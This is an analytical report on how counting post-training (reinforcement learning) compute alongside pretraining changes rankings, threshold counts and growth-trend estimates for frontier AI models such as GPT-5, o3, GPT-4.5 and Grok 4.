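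By central values, the pretraining-only order is Grok 3 and Grok 4 (tied), GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5. The whole-pipeline order is Grok 4, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, o3. Counting the whole pipeline therefore moves Grok 4 ahead of Grok 3 and GPT-5 ahead of o3.

### When two models swap places

A model's whole-pipeline count is its pretraining compute multiplied by 1 plus its post-training ratio. Suppose model A used more pretraining compute than model B. B overtakes A in the whole-pipeline ranking if

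(1 + B's ratio) ÷ (1 + A's ratio) > A's pretraining ÷ B's pretraining.

For o3 and GPT-5, the right-hand side is 3.8e25 ÷ 3e25, or 1.27. The left-hand side is larger, at 1.67 ÷ 1.17, or 1.42, so GPT-5 moves ahead of o3.

A model with less pretraining compute than another can overtake it in the whole-pipeline count only if it has the higher ratio of post-training to pretraining compute. If no model's ratio exceeds 200%, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, adding post-training can at most triple a model's compute, so two models whose pretraining compute differs by more than a factor of three keep their order. When ratios were around 1%, only models with nearly equal pretraining compute could swap places.

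### o3 and GPT-5

If o3's RL compute was 10% of its pretraining compute, GPT-5's would have to be about 39% of its own for GPT-5 to pass o3 in total training compute. If o3's ratio was 30%, the threshold for GPT-5 rises to 65%. Both thresholds are well inside Epoch AI's range of 10–200%, so the two models could plausibly switch places in the ranking when RL is counted.

But it isn't clear that o3 was ahead on pretraining. The 3.8e25 figure for its base model comes from benchmark scores, and the 3e25 figure for GPT-5 comes from guesses about its size and data. Even if both figures deserved Epoch AI's best confidence grade (a factor of three either way) and their errors were independent, o3's recorded lead of 27% would have only about a 60% chance of being real. A lead would have to be nearly fivefold to be 95% certain. GPT-5 leads by only 11% on the whole-pipeline count, so the order of the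 two models is not much more reliable than chance on either count.

### GPT-4.5 and o3

GPT-4.5 ranks above o3 whether the count covers only pretraining or the whole pipeline. Its central estimate is five or six times o3's. Even the lowest figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4e25 FLOP, is above o3's total of 4.9e25, which is 3.8e25 for pretraining plus 30% for RL. To match that lowest figure, o3's RL compute would have to reach 68% of its pretraining compute.

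GPT-4.5 and o3 tie at about 6.5e25 only if GPT-4.5 is at the bottom of its range and both GPT-4o's pretraining and o3's RL are at the top of theirs. The 6.4e25 and 3.8e25 estimates also come from the same benchmark method, so a bias that affected both equally would not change the models' order.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI says GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5. How much RL it would take to make that wrong depends mainly on the estimate for GPT-4.5. This table shows the post-training ratio at which GPT-5 would draw level, ignoring GPT-4.5's own small post-training stage:

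| GPT-5's pretraining | GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 | GPT-4.5 at 1e26 | GPT-4.5 at 2.3e26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8e25 | 256% | 456% | 1,178% |
| 3e25 | 113% | 233% | 667% |
| 7.5e25 | Already ahead | 33% | 207% |

The result changes between the first two columns when GPT-5's pretraining compute is set to Epoch AI's median of 3e25 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 took 1e26 FLOP, GPT-5 would need a ratio of 233% to match it, which is outside Epoch AI's range. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP, a ratio of 113% would be enough, which is within the range.

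The hardware evidence favors the higher figures for GPT-4.5, and the lower benchmark estimate doesn't rule them out. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the 90% range of its errors was a factor of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP, while the true value was 1.0e24. The central hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is 3.6 times the benchmark estimate, which would be a large error for the method but within the 90% range.

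The bottom row shows a second way Epoch AI's ordering could be wrong. If GPT-5 was considerably larger than Epoch AI thinks, an ordinary amount of RL would take its training compute past 1e26 FLOP. That case assumes 250 billion active parameters, for which there is no direct evidence.

People who repeat the comparison sometimes change which compute they count. Transformer reports Epoch AI's finding as GPT-5 using less *pretraining* compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI compared whole final training runs. The reworded claim is more likely to be true than the original. GPT-4.5 used almost no compute for post-training, so if GPT-5's total is lower, its pretraining compute is almost certainly lower too. But GPT-5 could have used less pretraining compute and still have a higher total.

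### Grok 3 and Grok 4

According to xAI, Grok 3 and Grok 4 used the same amount of pretraining compute. If Grok 3's RL is ignored, the whole-pipeline count ranks Grok 4 higher, with 20% more compute on the lowest reading of xAI's launch slide and twice as much if the slide indicates equal FLOP for RL and pretraining.

Counting Grok 3's RL narrows the gap slightly. That RL took a tenth as much compute as Grok 4's, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Grok 4's lead is therefore 18% (1.2 ÷ 1.02) if its ratio of RL to pretraining compute was 20%, and 82% (2 ÷ 1.1) if the ratio was 100%. xAI describes the increase in RL compute as "over an order of magnitude", so Grok 3's RL may have taken slightly less than a tenth, which would make the lead slightly larger.

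A different launch claim supports the smaller lead. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said the company's cluster had allowed ten times as much RL compute as any rival model had used. If the rival with the most RL compute was o3, at 4e24 to 1.1e25 FLOP, ten times that is 4e25 to 1.1e26. That range includes the commentators' figures of 6e25 and 9e25 for Grok 4 but is far below the 3e26 that equal FLOP would require. Ba could not measure OpenAI's compute, though, so his claim is only a rough check.

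Which model used more compute is much more certain than how much more it used. An error in the pretraining estimate changes the figures for both models by the same factor, so it cancels out of the comparison. Grok 4 therefore ranks above Grok 3 on the whole-pipeline count even if nobody knows their pretraining compute to within a factor of two. For the same reason, o3 ranks above GPT-4o, provided that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o.

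### GPT-4.5 and the Grok models

The order of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 depends on the estimate for GPT-4.5. The choice of count hardly affects it, since both models had small post-training stages. On Epoch AI's list, Grok 3 has seven times as much compute as GPT-4.5, but the central estimates in the table differ by only about 30%, and the top of GPT-4.5's range is above Grok 3's central value.

If GPT-4.5 used 4.0e26 FLOP, the top of that range, it would lead on pretraining compute, and Grok 4 would need a ratio of about 35% to overtake it when the whole pipeline is counted. Equal FLOP (100%) or equal chip time with training on every rollout token (50%) would be enough, but the commentators' 20% and 30% would not.

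The order of Grok 3 and Grok 4 depends on whether we count only pretraining compute or the whole pipeline, and the order of o3 and GPT-5 may too. Better information about GPT-4.5 would help settle the other close comparisons more than choosing a count would.

### Top-5 and top-10 lists

A change of count can change whether Epoch AI flags a model as frontier, and GPT-5 is an example. The comparison below ranks GPT-5 against the models on the 1e25 list from mid-2025, adding Grok 4 at Epoch AI's figure of 5e26 and leaving out Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training.

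| Place | Model | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 4 | 5e26 |
| 2 | Grok 3 | 4.6e26 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 |
| 4 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 |
| 5–6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0e25 |
| 7–8 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8e25 |
| 9–10 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4-Plus | 3.6e25 |
| 11 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 |
| 12 | Grok 2 | 3.0e25 |

GPT-5 ties with Grok 2 for 12th place if only its pretraining compute (3e25 FLOP) is counted, and ties for fifth if the whole pipeline (5e25 FLOP) is counted. It enters the top 10 if its post-training compute is more than 20% of its pretraining compute, which is probably the case. It reaches the older top-5 cut-off if that ratio is at least 67%, which is about as likely as not, because Epoch AI's two median estimates imply a ratio of exactly 67%.

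The ranking omits eight of the 33 models on the list, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they have no compute figure. Some or all of them may be above 3.6e25, which would raise the threshold for GPT-5.

The cut-off also depends on whether a fine-tuned version counts as a separate model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3. If xAI trained Grok 4 from Grok 3's base model, those two would also count as one under the same rule. The models ranked below them would then move up a place, making Claude 3.7 Sonnet the tenth model, and GPT-5 would need a ratio of only 13% to pass it.

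Merging versions also doesn't settle which compute figure to record. The choice makes little difference for V3 and R1, but for the two Grok models it is between about 3.1e26 and 3.9e26, or 6e26 if xAI meant equal FLOP. A ranking that merges versions and keeps the first release's figure is close to a pretraining-only ranking, even if the column isn't labelled that way.

Without merging, the whole-pipeline count always ranks a fine-tuned version at least as high as its base model, because the version's total includes the base model's compute plus its own. Ten lightly fine-tuned versions of the world's largest model would fill the top 10.

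### Counts of models above 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP

When Epoch AI counts models above 1e25 FLOP, it likewise doesn't separately count releases built on a listed model. Its total of 33 excludes variants of Llama 3.1-405B, for example, but includes o1 and o3 as well as GPT-4o. If OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI presumes elsewhere, applying the rule strictly would reduce the count to 31.

Counting every variant would change the tally far more than adding RL compute would. Post-training that uses as much compute as pretraining can lift a model over a threshold only if pretraining alone reached at least half of it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.9e24 FLOP, would have needed post-training compute equal to 27% of its pretraining compute to cross 1e25. OpenAI's o3-mini might also cross 1e25 with RL compute included. Epoch AI estimates that its presumed base, GPT-4o mini, used between 1e24 and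 1e25 FLOP, and an RL stage that added 30% would bring the total above 1e25 only if the base used more than 7.7e24. Epoch AI thinks the o-series mini models are probably below 1e25 because they are small.

The count could matter most at this level for another 22 models that Epoch AI believes are below 1e25 FLOP, though it can't rule out that they are above it. Counting a substantial RL stage could put some of them over the threshold, but for many the uncertainty about pretraining compute is larger than any plausible RL stage.

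Two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, are above the 1e26 line. GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4 are between 5e25 and 1e26. Doubling the compute of all four would raise the number above the line from two to six. But GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra had no large RL stage, and Behemoth was unfinished. Only Claude Sonnet 4 is a reasoning model, and it would need added compute equal to its listed figure, which Epoch AI marks as speculative.

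Of the five models in the first table, the two Grok models are above 1e26 FLOP under either count, and o3 is below it under both. Whether GPT-4.5 is above it depends on which estimate is right, not on which count is used. GPT-5 exceeds 1e26 FLOP only if its base model is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate or its RL stage is larger than the top of Epoch AI's range.

How variants are counted matters more as the number of large models grows. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Epoch AI counted separate pretraining runs, but notes that some policy frameworks may count each deployed variant instead. If every run led to three released versions, counting variants would raise the median projection to about 90 models, more than the 80 runs in the aggressive scenario.

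When the threshold is relative, counting the whole pipeline can move a model to either side of it. For the same projection, Epoch AI classes a model as near the frontier if it used more than 10% of the compute of the largest run. On pretraining alone, the largest run is Grok 4's, at 3e26 FLOP, so GPT-5's 3e25 is exactly at the threshold. On the whole-pipeline count, GPT-5 rises to 5e25. That is above the threshold if Grok 4's post-training used 30% as much compute as its pretraining, which puts the threshold at 3.9e25, but below it if the ratio was 100%, which puts the threshold at 6e25. The median number of models near the frontier has historically been three, so adding or removing one is a large change.

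### Ranking by chip-hours and dollars

A ranking by chip-hours gives RL more weight, because RL usually runs at lower utilization than pretraining. The next table converts the central FLOP estimates for o3 and GPT-5 into hours on Nvidia H100 chips, assuming 35% utilization for pretraining and 10% for RL. The hours for the other three models come from evidence about their hardware. Costs for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 3 assume $2 per chip-hour.

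| Model | H100-hours | Cost | Source of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 246 million | $490 million | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | 200 million | $400 million | R&D World |
| GPT-4.5 | 185 million | $390 million | Midpoint of Epoch AI's inputs |
| GPT-5 | 80 million | $160 million | Converted from FLOP |
| o3 | 49 million | $98 million | Converted from FLOP |

Ranking the models by chip-hours gives the same order as the whole-pipeline ranking, but GPT-5 is much closer to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 leads by a factor of 2.3 in chip-hours, compared with 4.6 in FLOP. In the swap condition, each post-training ratio now has to be multiplied by pretraining utilization divided by RL utilization, which is 3.5 here.

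| GPT-4.5's compute | Ratio GPT-5 needs in FLOP | In chip-hours, utilization gap of 3.5 | In chip-hours, utilization gap of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4e25 | 113% | 32% | 49% |
| 1e26 | 233% | 67% | 101% |
| 2.3e26 | 667% | 190% | 290% |

The last column uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's utilization ranges for converting training compute into dollars. If GPT-4.5 took 1e26 FLOP, GPT-5 could have used as many chip-hours with only half the FLOP, given an RL stage typical of its generation. The claim that GPT-5 was the smaller run is therefore much stronger if size is measured in FLOP rather than chip-hours.

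On either reading of xAI's slide, the gap between Grok 3's pretraining and Grok 4's total is wider in chip-hours than in FLOP. If Grok 4's RL took as much chip time as pretraining, its total would be about 400 million chip-hours, twice Grok 3's pretraining. If RL instead used as much FLOP as pretraining, at 3.5 times lower utilization, the total would be about 4.5 times Grok 3's pretraining chip-hours. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is 246 million chip-hours, 23% more than the 200 million reported for Grok 3. If both figures are right, Grok 4's RL took at most about 46 million chip-hours plus whatever RL the Grok 3 figure includes, which is too little for either reading.

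Emissions would be a poor substitute for training compute in ranking models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted about 150,000 tons of CO₂ equivalent, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 72,816 tons. The first estimate is about twice the second, a larger gap than the one between Grok 3 and Grok 4 in most of the comparisons above.

Training cost tracks chip-hours only when developers pay similar hourly prices. Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour for GPT-4.5, but only $1.90 to $2.20 for Grok 4. To cost as much as Grok 4, GPT-4.5 would have needed 163 million chip-hours at $3 per hour, a third fewer than Grok 4 used, or 327 million at $1.50.

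## What the choice does to long-run trend lines

Researchers measure growth in training compute by plotting each model's FLOP against its release date on a logarithmic axis and fitting a straight line. A slope of 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, for example, means that compute grows fivefold a year (10^0.7) and doubles every 5.2 months. Raising every point by the same factor moves the line up without changing its slope, so counting post-training raises the growth rate only if it adds proportionally more to later models than to earlier ones.

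### The main trend studies

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The full text of the analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, rounds this to a factor of 10 a year. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough detail to estimate how much. It counted operations where it could, and otherwise multiplied hardware time by an assumed utilization, usually 33%.

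Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and counted only the final training run of each. They found that training compute grew slowly until 2010 and much faster afterwards. They put the largest models since late 2015 on a separate, slower trend, though they say they aren't confident in that division. For the period OpenAI studied, their data give a doubling time of 3.7 months, nearly the same as OpenAI's result.

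In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 333 compute estimates and recommended summarizing the growth as 4–5× a year. Its dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives 5× a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

| Study | Sample | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent systems | 2012–2018 | About 10× | 3.4 months |
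| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 models | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 at release | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
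| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top 5 language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The estimated growth rate of training compute depends heavily on which models are included. Epoch AI found that compute grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024 among models that ranked in the top 10 at release. Sevilla and colleagues' definition of large-scale models would have given 3.7× on the same data. Among all notable language models since June 2017, compute grew 9.5× a year, because language models started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020.

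None of these studies fits separate trends to pretraining and post-training compute. For most of the period this made little difference to the figures for language models, but the data also included systems that had no pretraining.

### Game-playing systems in the data

Four of OpenAI's 15 systems learned to play games through RL: DQN, a bot for the video game Dota 2, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. DeepMind trained the last two from scratch on games they played against themselves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the AlphaZero paper, describes the system as learning its move probabilities and position values entirely from self-play.

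Self-play is the equivalent of generating rollouts, and it takes far more compute than the updates do. AlphaZero runs about 800 forward passes through its network to search ahead before each move. Training on the resulting position takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so generating a position takes about 270 times as much compute as training on it once. A blog analysis titled *AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero played 5 million games of about 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move. Finishing them in three days would have taken about 2,000 of Google's TPU chips in parallel.

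OpenAI doesn't show its calculation for AlphaGo Zero, but the total must include self-play because it is too large to cover only the updates. OpenAI puts AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, at about 4.7e17 FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times that, or about 1.4e23 FLOP. DeepMind trained the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which had about 80 convolutional layers, on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Those updates come to only about 6.4e20 FLOP.

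In 2024, Epoch AI still counted self-play as training compute, but it left AlphaGo Zero and a related system, AlphaGo Master, out of its preferred fit for frontier models because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them would have lowered the estimated growth rate after 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year, since two very high points in 2017 make later growth look slower.

Epoch AI has since changed the figure. Its current table of notable models lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP, more than 200 times below OpenAI's figure and almost exactly what the updates alone would take. This match strongly suggests that Epoch AI no longer counts self-play for this system, but Epoch AI gives no reason in the table, and its *Changelog* doesn't mention the revision.

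Excluding self-play compute affects an earlier debate about whether growth had stopped. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov (2021) argued that OpenAI's trend had broken down. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the argument relied on the fact that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Without self-play, the largest run by October 2017 in Epoch AI's current table is Google's translation system GNMT, at 6.6e21 FLOP, and GPT-3 used 47 times as much. The record therefore grew by a factor of 1.5 or 47 over the same 31 months, depending on whether self-play counts.

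Sevilla and colleagues tested how much the AlphaGo systems affected the trend by fitting a line only to models that had set a compute record since 2016. With AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master included, compute doubled every 8.5 months according to their table, or every year according to their text. Without them, it doubled every 7.5 months, and the line fitted the remaining models much better.

The fast growth that OpenAI reported depends less on self-play. GNMT came out four years after AlexNet and used 14,000 times as much compute, so compute grew about 11× a year even without counting game-playing systems. Self-play mainly affects how sharply growth appears to slow after 2017.

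Other RL systems still have high figures in Epoch AI's table, including DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, at 1.1e23 FLOP. The table doesn't show whether those figures include the compute used to generate games. The same question applies to reasoning models, but the answer usually changes their figures less, because generating a token takes a single forward pass.

### How much post-training can change a growth rate

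Since a whole-pipeline count is pretraining compute times (1 + post-training ratio), its annual growth over a period is

growth in pretraining × [(1 + ratio at the end) ÷ (1 + ratio at the start)]^(1 ÷ years).

If the ratio rises from 1% to 100% in two years, the term in brackets is 2 ÷ 1.01, or 1.98. Its square root is 1.41, so the annual growth factor for total compute is 1.41 times that for pretraining compute. If pretraining compute grows 3× a year, total compute grows 4.2× a year.

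Over six years, the same rise in the ratio has a smaller effect on annual growth, because the sixth root of 1.98 is only 1.12. Growth of 5× a year becomes 5.6×. The table shows the results for other final ratios, all starting from 1%.

| Ratio at the end | 3× a year over two years becomes | 5× a year over six years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1× | 5.1× |
| 30% | 3.4× | 5.2× |
| 100% | 4.2× | 5.6× |
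| 200% | 5.2× | 6.0× |

These figures compare only the first and last models. A fitted line also uses the models in between, most of which came out before RL compute became large. Suppose models are spread evenly over the six years and the ratio stays at 1% for the first four, then rises tenfold a year to 100%. The fitted growth rate rises only from 5× to 5.2×. Both 5.2× and 5.6× are within Epoch AI's 4× to 6× interval for language models.

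The models that actually set compute records show a similarly small effect. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-3 (May 2020) at 3.1e23 FLOP, Grok 3 at 3.5e26 and Grok 4 (July 2025) at 5.0e26. Compute therefore grew 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If Grok 4's pretraining used the full amount listed for Grok 3, the pretraining-only rate is 4.0× a year. Over five years or more, choosing the wrong count changes the estimated growth rate only slightly.

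The choice can affect the growth rate much more over a shorter period. From Grok 3 to Grok 4, pretraining compute didn't grow, while total training compute grew by 43% in under five months, a rate of about 2.5× a year. Fits are also least precise over short periods. Epoch AI estimated that compute for notable models grew 4.4× a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. An analyst looking for a recent change in the trend therefore has to deal with both a large effect from the choice of which compute to count and a large statistical error.

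The effect on growth also ends when the ratio stops changing. If every model from 2027 on had a ratio of 100%, whole-pipeline compute would be twice pretraining compute but would grow at the same rate.

### The step created by mixed entries

If a database records only pretraining compute for older models and whole-pipeline compute for newer ones, the recorded values jump where the method changes. A trend line fitted across that jump overstates the growth in training compute.

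Suppose every model in a two-year period uses as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and pretraining compute grows 3× a year. Total compute then also grows 3× a year. If first-year entries leave out post-training and second-year entries include it, the second-year figures are twice as large as they should be relative to the first-year ones. A line fitted to evenly spaced models would show growth of about 5× a year, although pretraining compute and total compute both grew 3× a year.

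This introduces little error if the older models had small post-training stages, as most language models did before late 2024. The risk of error is greatest for models from late 2024 onward, some of which had substantial RL stages that outsiders could not measure.

Epoch AI's table already appears to be mixed in this way. It lists DeepSeek-R1 at 4.0e24 FLOP and its base model V3 at 3.4e24. The difference of 6e23 is Epoch AI's original estimate of R1's main RL phase, which DeepSeek's later disclosure showed to be too high. But the table lists Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B at 3.5e24, the same as Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was built on. Either Epoch AI left out QwQ's RL stage, or the stage was too small to change the rounded figure.

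The table has no entries for o1, o3 or GPT-5. Epoch AI removes models without a compute figure before fitting the line, which excludes some of the models where RL matters most. If RL compute is missing mainly for newer, closed models, the line is too flat, which is the opposite of the error in the two-year example.

Counting the same base model more than once can also flatten a trend line. Google's U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, two further-trained versions of PaLM, are both listed at 2.5e24 FLOP, the same as PaLM, but about six months later. A whole-pipeline total should include PaLM's compute, but in a regression this makes one large pretraining run contribute three points, two of them for later models that added little training.

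### Why RL could not keep growing tenfold every few months

OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. In May 2025, Epoch AI analyst Josh You predicted that if that pace continued, RL compute would reach the scale of the largest total training runs, perhaps within a year, and its growth would then slow to the overall rate of about 4× a year.

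RL compute is part of total training compute, so scaling up RL raises the total more as RL's share grows. When RL is 1% of the total, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Doing that in four months would require a developer's largest run to grow more in that time than the field's largest runs normally grow in a year.

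The date when RL compute catches up with the largest training runs depends on how much compute RL started with. You's footnote starts from DeepSeek-R1 and assumes RL compute grows 10× every three to five months. If R1's RL took 6e23 FLOP and the largest total runs were at 1e26 FLOP and growing 4× a year, RL would catch up in 8 to 15 months. R1's main RL phase probably took closer to 1.2e23 FLOP, in which case it would take 10 to 19 months. Counting from R1's release in January 2025, RL would then catch up between November 2025 and August 2026.

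Growth in RL compute must have slowed by now. At 10× every four months, it would have grown about 100,000-fold between o3's release in April 2025 and December 2026. Even if o3's RL took only 4e24 FLOP, an RL run would now take 4e29 FLOP. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, would need about 25 years to finish that run at 35% utilization.

The start of the slowdown is harder to date. xAI said in July 2025, two months after You's article, that it had run Grok 4's RL at the scale of pretraining, so one company may have reached the limit earlier than You expected. The secondhand claim that Cursor used more compute on post-training than on pretraining for Composer 1.5 also suggests an earlier limit, but the base model's pretraining run was probably much smaller than the largest ones. A proper test of the forecast would need RL compute figures for several generations of a leading company's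 models, and none of the 2026 disclosures provides them.

Josh You also suggested that progress in reasoning models might slow after convergence. That hasn't happened on Epoch AI's own capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to its November 2026 dashboard, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. This doesn't show that RL compute kept growing quickly, because developers may have compensated with better methods or data.

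### Grok 4 as the largest known run

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing 5× a year, it would have reached 3.5e27 FLOP by September 2026. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate would give 2.7e27 and 4.3e27 FLOP.

One explanation is that growth slowed. If no model had exceeded Grok 4's training compute by September 2026, the record would have grown 3.2× a year since GPT-3, compared with 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

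The other explanation is that larger runs took place but outsiders couldn't estimate them. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had already listed undisclosed models as one possible cause of the slower growth they found among large models, along with chip shortages, engineering difficulties and limited budgets.

Epoch AI's pages are weak evidence for a slowdown because they may be out of date. The newest model in its table of notable models is from September 2025, and the accompanying text describes a database of 2,700 models, about a thousand fewer than Epoch AI had by November 2026. The absence of a larger model from that table is therefore almost no evidence that there were none in 2026.

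The dashboard's 5× growth rate doesn't rule out a slowdown either. Suppose compute grew 5× a year from January 2020 to July 2025 and then stopped growing. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models through November 2026 would still show growth of about 4.3× a year, which is inside Epoch AI's interval. According to the dashboard, compute among the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5× a year, that would take 5.7 years, which suggests that the underlying data end in about September 2025.

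### Growth in spending and chip supply

Spending data provide a partial check on compute growth that doesn't depend on developers disclosing FLOP. The annual growth factor for compute should roughly equal the growth factor for spending multiplied by the improvement in chip performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs have grown 3.5× a year, and performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2× a year, close to the reported 5× for compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found slower cost growth in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, at 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0× to 3.1×.

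More recent indicators suggest that compute is growing more slowly than 5× a year. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute grew 1.8× from 2024 to 2025. With the same improvement in chips, its compute would grow about 2.7×. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. One company's compute can grow faster than the supply of chips if it buys a larger share of them, but the whole industry's compute can't do so for long.

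If the largest run had grown 2.5× to 2.7× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 1.5e27 to 1.7e27 FLOP by September 2026. That is less than half of what the 5× trend predicts, but three times Grok 4's figure. So growth may have slowed, and larger runs may also have gone undisclosed. The resources for a larger run almost certainly existed, given the size of Colossus 2 and Anthropic's spending in 2026.

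Spending figures don't show how developers used the extra compute. Final training runs used an estimated tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If that share fell to a twentieth and the compute budget stayed the same, the runs would be half as large. A company could also put all of its extra compute into RL or all of it into pretraining, and its total spending would be the same.

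### The dispute over whether the scale-up has stalled

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the scale-up of leading models has stalled. The usual evidence for this view is GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Transformer reports that each main GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than its predecessor, and that another such step would have required about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining. GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment, and OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5.

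Epoch AI's researchers describe this as a pause caused by a chip shortage. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. At 35% utilization, 200,000 H100s would take about five and a half months to finish that run. Scaling GPT-4's pretraining up by 100 times in a shorter period would tie up even more chips, which OpenAI also needed to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You said that using about half the fleet for three months would be "pretty irresponsible".

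They also point out that reasoning training was a cheaper way to improve models than another large pretraining run. This advantage should shrink as RL training grows. Epoch AI's researchers expected post-training to grow rapidly for little more than a year, after which large pretraining runs might become attractive again.

The two sides disagree less about recent growth than about what comes next. In late 2025, You expected no new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Measured from Grok 3's 3.5e26 FLOP in February 2025, that is growth of only 1.4× to 1.7× a year, depending on when in 2027 the run finishes. Someone who accepts these numbers could call the slowdown a pause if they expect pretraining growth to speed up again when more data centers open, or a stall if they don't.

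In You's view, the earlier pace of the GPT series was also unusually fast. Making a model 100 times larger every two years requires compute to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. Doing so every three years requires a little under fivefold annual growth, which is close to the long-run trend but well above the 2.5× annual growth in chip sales.

Most of the evidence for a stall is about pretraining. Grok 4 set a new record for whole-pipeline compute, although GPT-5 probably still used less than GPT-4.5. A claim that "training compute" has stalled therefore goes beyond the evidence unless it is clearly limited to pretraining. Likewise, a rising whole-pipeline trend line doesn't show that pretraining compute is growing again.

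### How to publish a consistent series

The clearest solution is to publish separate series for pretraining and post-training. Readers could then see whether growth came from larger base models or from more RL. The post-training column in the files that DataHub republishes could supply the second series if Epoch AI added that column to the file of notable models. Systems such as AlphaGo Zero would appear only in an RL series, since they had no pretraining.

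Where the stages can't be separated, a single total is still useful if its definition specifies whether it includes the base model, rollouts, discarded attempts and synthetic data. A database that changes its definition should recalculate the older entries and record the change, as the revision to AlphaGo Zero shows.

Ranges are the most practical option for closed models. If analysts roughly know a model's pretraining compute but not its RL compute, they can use pretraining alone as the lower bound and add the largest plausible RL stage for the upper bound. DataHub's copy has columns for both bounds.

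The steepest possible trend line comes from low values for early models and high values for late ones, and the flattest from the opposite combination, so fitting one line through all the lower bounds and another through all the upper bounds would miss part of the range of possible growth rates. Researchers could instead draw a random post-training ratio for each model, within limits that suit its release date and type, refit the line, and repeat this many times. Sevilla and colleagues did something similar for general estimation error, multiplying each compute figure by a random number between one-half and two. A post-training adjustment should only raise a pretraining-only figure, and it should be larger for recent reasoning models than for models from 2020.

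## Whether compute from different stages can be added

A whole-pipeline count gives a FLOP of RL the same weight as a FLOP of pretraining. Whether equal weighting is appropriate depends on what the total is used for.

Compute from pretraining and RL can be added to measure the resources used, because both stages do the same kind of arithmetic. To estimate cost from the sum, analysts still have to adjust for RL's lower hardware utilization.

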